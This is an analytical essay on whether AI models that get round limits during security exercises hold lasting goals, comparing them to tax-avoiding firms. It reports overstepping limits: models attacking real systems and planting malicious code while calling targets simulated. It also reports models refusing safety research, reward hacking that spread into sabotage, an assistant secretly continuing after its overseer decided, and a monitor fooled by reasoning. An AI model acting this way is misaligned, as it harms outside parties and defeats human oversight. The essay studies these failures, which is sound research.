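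Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, as the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

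A model that merely misjudged its surroundings should sometimes mistake a simulation for reality and sometimes mistake reality for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many programmers do. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the models' motive was probably to complete the task.

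Anthropic tested the same suspicion by separately showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the model's incident. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1 percent of its actions.

Part of this difference may have a more innocent explanation. The exercise did begin in a simulation, and the instructions had said that there was no internet, so the model, unlike the fresh copies, had reasons to expect a fake internet. It may have stuck to its first impression, as people do. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went ahead just as often in the replays where it had admitted that the site might be real.

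The AI system's misunderstanding is hard to separate from its drive to finish the task here, because the drive seems to have produced much of the misunderstanding. Similarly, a business owner who wants a tax deduction badly enough may come to sincerely believe that a dinner was a conference.

### Blocking a route

For firms, the most useful test was to block one method of avoiding tax and see whether they found another. Anthropic ran a small version of this test by adding a program that blocks dangerous actions and gives the model the reason. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

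Minor variations on a refused action are close to what a habit would produce. Mythos 5's original run is stronger evidence of flexibility, because the model tried a long series of different approaches before one succeeded. It was clearly working toward something, but every approach served the exercise, so a drive to finish the exercise would explain the run as well as a lasting goal would.

A model may also stop only because it has run out of options. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

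| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
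| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 might lose its score if attacking were easier. In that respect, GPT-5.5 resembles an importer who pays duty because an export zone costs too much to set up. The models' reasons for not attacking come from their own written reasoning, which may not be accurate, and many runs mixed both reasons.

### Changing the payoff or removing the task

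Researchers can test whether a model has a drive to finish a task by giving it an acceptable way out. During one exercise, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into another organization's system after its target machine shut down automatically. In replays, researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began just after the target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns in every replay. When it began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of replays.

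An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its exercise without any such offer. It had accidentally made the exercise impossible and entered a command to abandon it, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine. A system whose goal was to break into computers wouldn't keep trying to quit. These results resemble GPT-5's on the contradictory programming tests, where most of the cheating stopped when it could hand the task back to a person.

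Researchers can also stop rewarding the evasive act. Anthropic built a simulation based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The exercise had no honest solution, and under its instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked it in 38 percent of runs.

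That version may have had a goal that went beyond its instructions. But it may also have learned in training that cheating earns a reward regardless of its instructions, and so had little reason to believe that this cheat wouldn't earn one. Changing the payoff is a fair test only if the model believes the payoff has changed. Firms usually can believe it, because a new tax law changes what they actually pay.

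The clearest test of a lasting goal would give a model the same access but no task that an attack could help it complete. The published replays mostly keep the exercise, so they provide little evidence of what these models would do without a task to finish.

### Checking without the model's word

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. A model's written reasoning has the same weakness as a tax return, because both come from the party being examined.

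Anthropic's monitoring had a similar problem. One of its monitors, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behavior, flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 record, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output contained a sign that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tools' output is sometimes false, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

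The September assessment found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. That counts against a hidden agenda, because a model that expected its overseers to object would have a reason to hide its actions. It is weaker evidence if the model thought it was in a harmless exercise and had nothing to hide. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27 percent versus 13 percent) when the researchers described their question as a private note that no operator would read. The September finding doesn't cover the AISI incident, in which the fake accounts were meant to deceive the maintainer.

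### When cheating spreads

Evasive behavior may spread beyond the task where an AI system learned it, which suggests more than a narrow habit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental model on programming tasks where it could earn a high score by cheating. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. When the training instructions described the cheating as permitted, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was much less common.

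This difference, which the amount of cheating can't explain, probably arose because the model learned something general about how to treat rules from cheating against them, but learned only how to get a score from permitted cheating. Similarly, an accountant who uses a loophole on a client's instructions may be honest elsewhere.

This is broader than a habit, but it doesn't yet show a lasting goal, because a model that breaks rules everywhere may have no common purpose in doing so. One test would be a task in which sabotaging a safety tool lowers the score. A model whose goal is a high score should leave the tool alone, but one that has learned to ignore rules in general might still sabotage it.

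Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its excuses. In about 0.025 percent of training attempts, the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website it was using was fake. Those websites were fake, and some of the tasks had no proper solution because they were badly designed. The model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. But this behavior became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't steadily rewarding it. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

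There is better evidence that training can make a model more willing to stop. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. The researchers later continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model's reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

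### Goals that the task didn't supply

Evasion is most likely to show a lasting goal when it doesn't help with the assigned task. Anthropic's researchers have collected examples of models acting on their own motivations against a user's instructions, such as to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulated case of this kind. Claude, playing an assistant called Atlas at an AI company, found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a new model and wrote to the fictional chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas said it respected his decision, then continued working behind the scenes.

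A drive to finish the task explains this poorly, because the chief executive had closed the matter. But the instructions may explain it, since they included the line "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Researchers could remove that line and run the scenario again. They could also make the new model a competitor's, to see whether Atlas cared about safety in general or only about its own company's release. If Atlas kept resisting in all these versions, a lasting goal would be much more likely, though it might be one that many people would approve of.

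In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instances. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety-related research. Consistent refusal can also reveal a lasting preference, but it isn't evasive, because the model refuses openly.

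### Where the comparison with firms breaks

Tax planning is usually lawful. A furniture maker that moves from one legal deduction to another hasn't disobeyed anyone, so its persistence shows that it wants money but not that it would ignore a prohibition. Several of the AI cases raise questions about both the system's goal and its willingness to ignore a prohibition. Mythos 5 was persistent, and it also crossed lines that it should have recognized without a written rule. A model could instead pursue its task by every permitted means and stop at the first forbidden one, and developers would probably be happy with it.

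A tax reform leaves a firm's owners much as they were, but a developer who corrects a model by training changes its weights. A test after the training examines a different system, so better behavior may reflect new goals, new habits or only more caution around tests. However, researchers can freeze a model, copy it and replay the same moment with one detail changed, which economists cannot do with a firm. Järviniemi and colleagues did this 225 times for each of ten models.

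Models may recognize a test, as Volkswagen's software did, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models were much more suspicious, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the newer models' improvement is genuine. A model may also behave worse than usual if it thinks nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may be too high. This is one reason to pay attention to minor incidents on real websites, which don't depend on how convincing a simulation is.

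Finally, a change of method is weaker evidence of a goal in a model than in a firm, because switching can take a model very little effort. A firm that wants a new tax scheme has to pay a lawyer and perhaps set up a subsidiary, so it has to care about the result. A model can try another approach in its next step, and training on difficult tasks teaches it to do so. If a system without the suspected goal would switch 60 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent assumed earlier for a firm with one habit, the probability of a goal after a switch falls from 90 percent to 61 percent.

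A more informative test would require the model to give up something else to pursue the suspected goal. If that goal is avoiding shutdown, researchers could make the model choose between finishing its task and staying on, with a clear instruction that the task comes first. If it repeatedly gave up the task to stay on, across otherwise unrelated tasks, a drive to finish could not explain its behavior.
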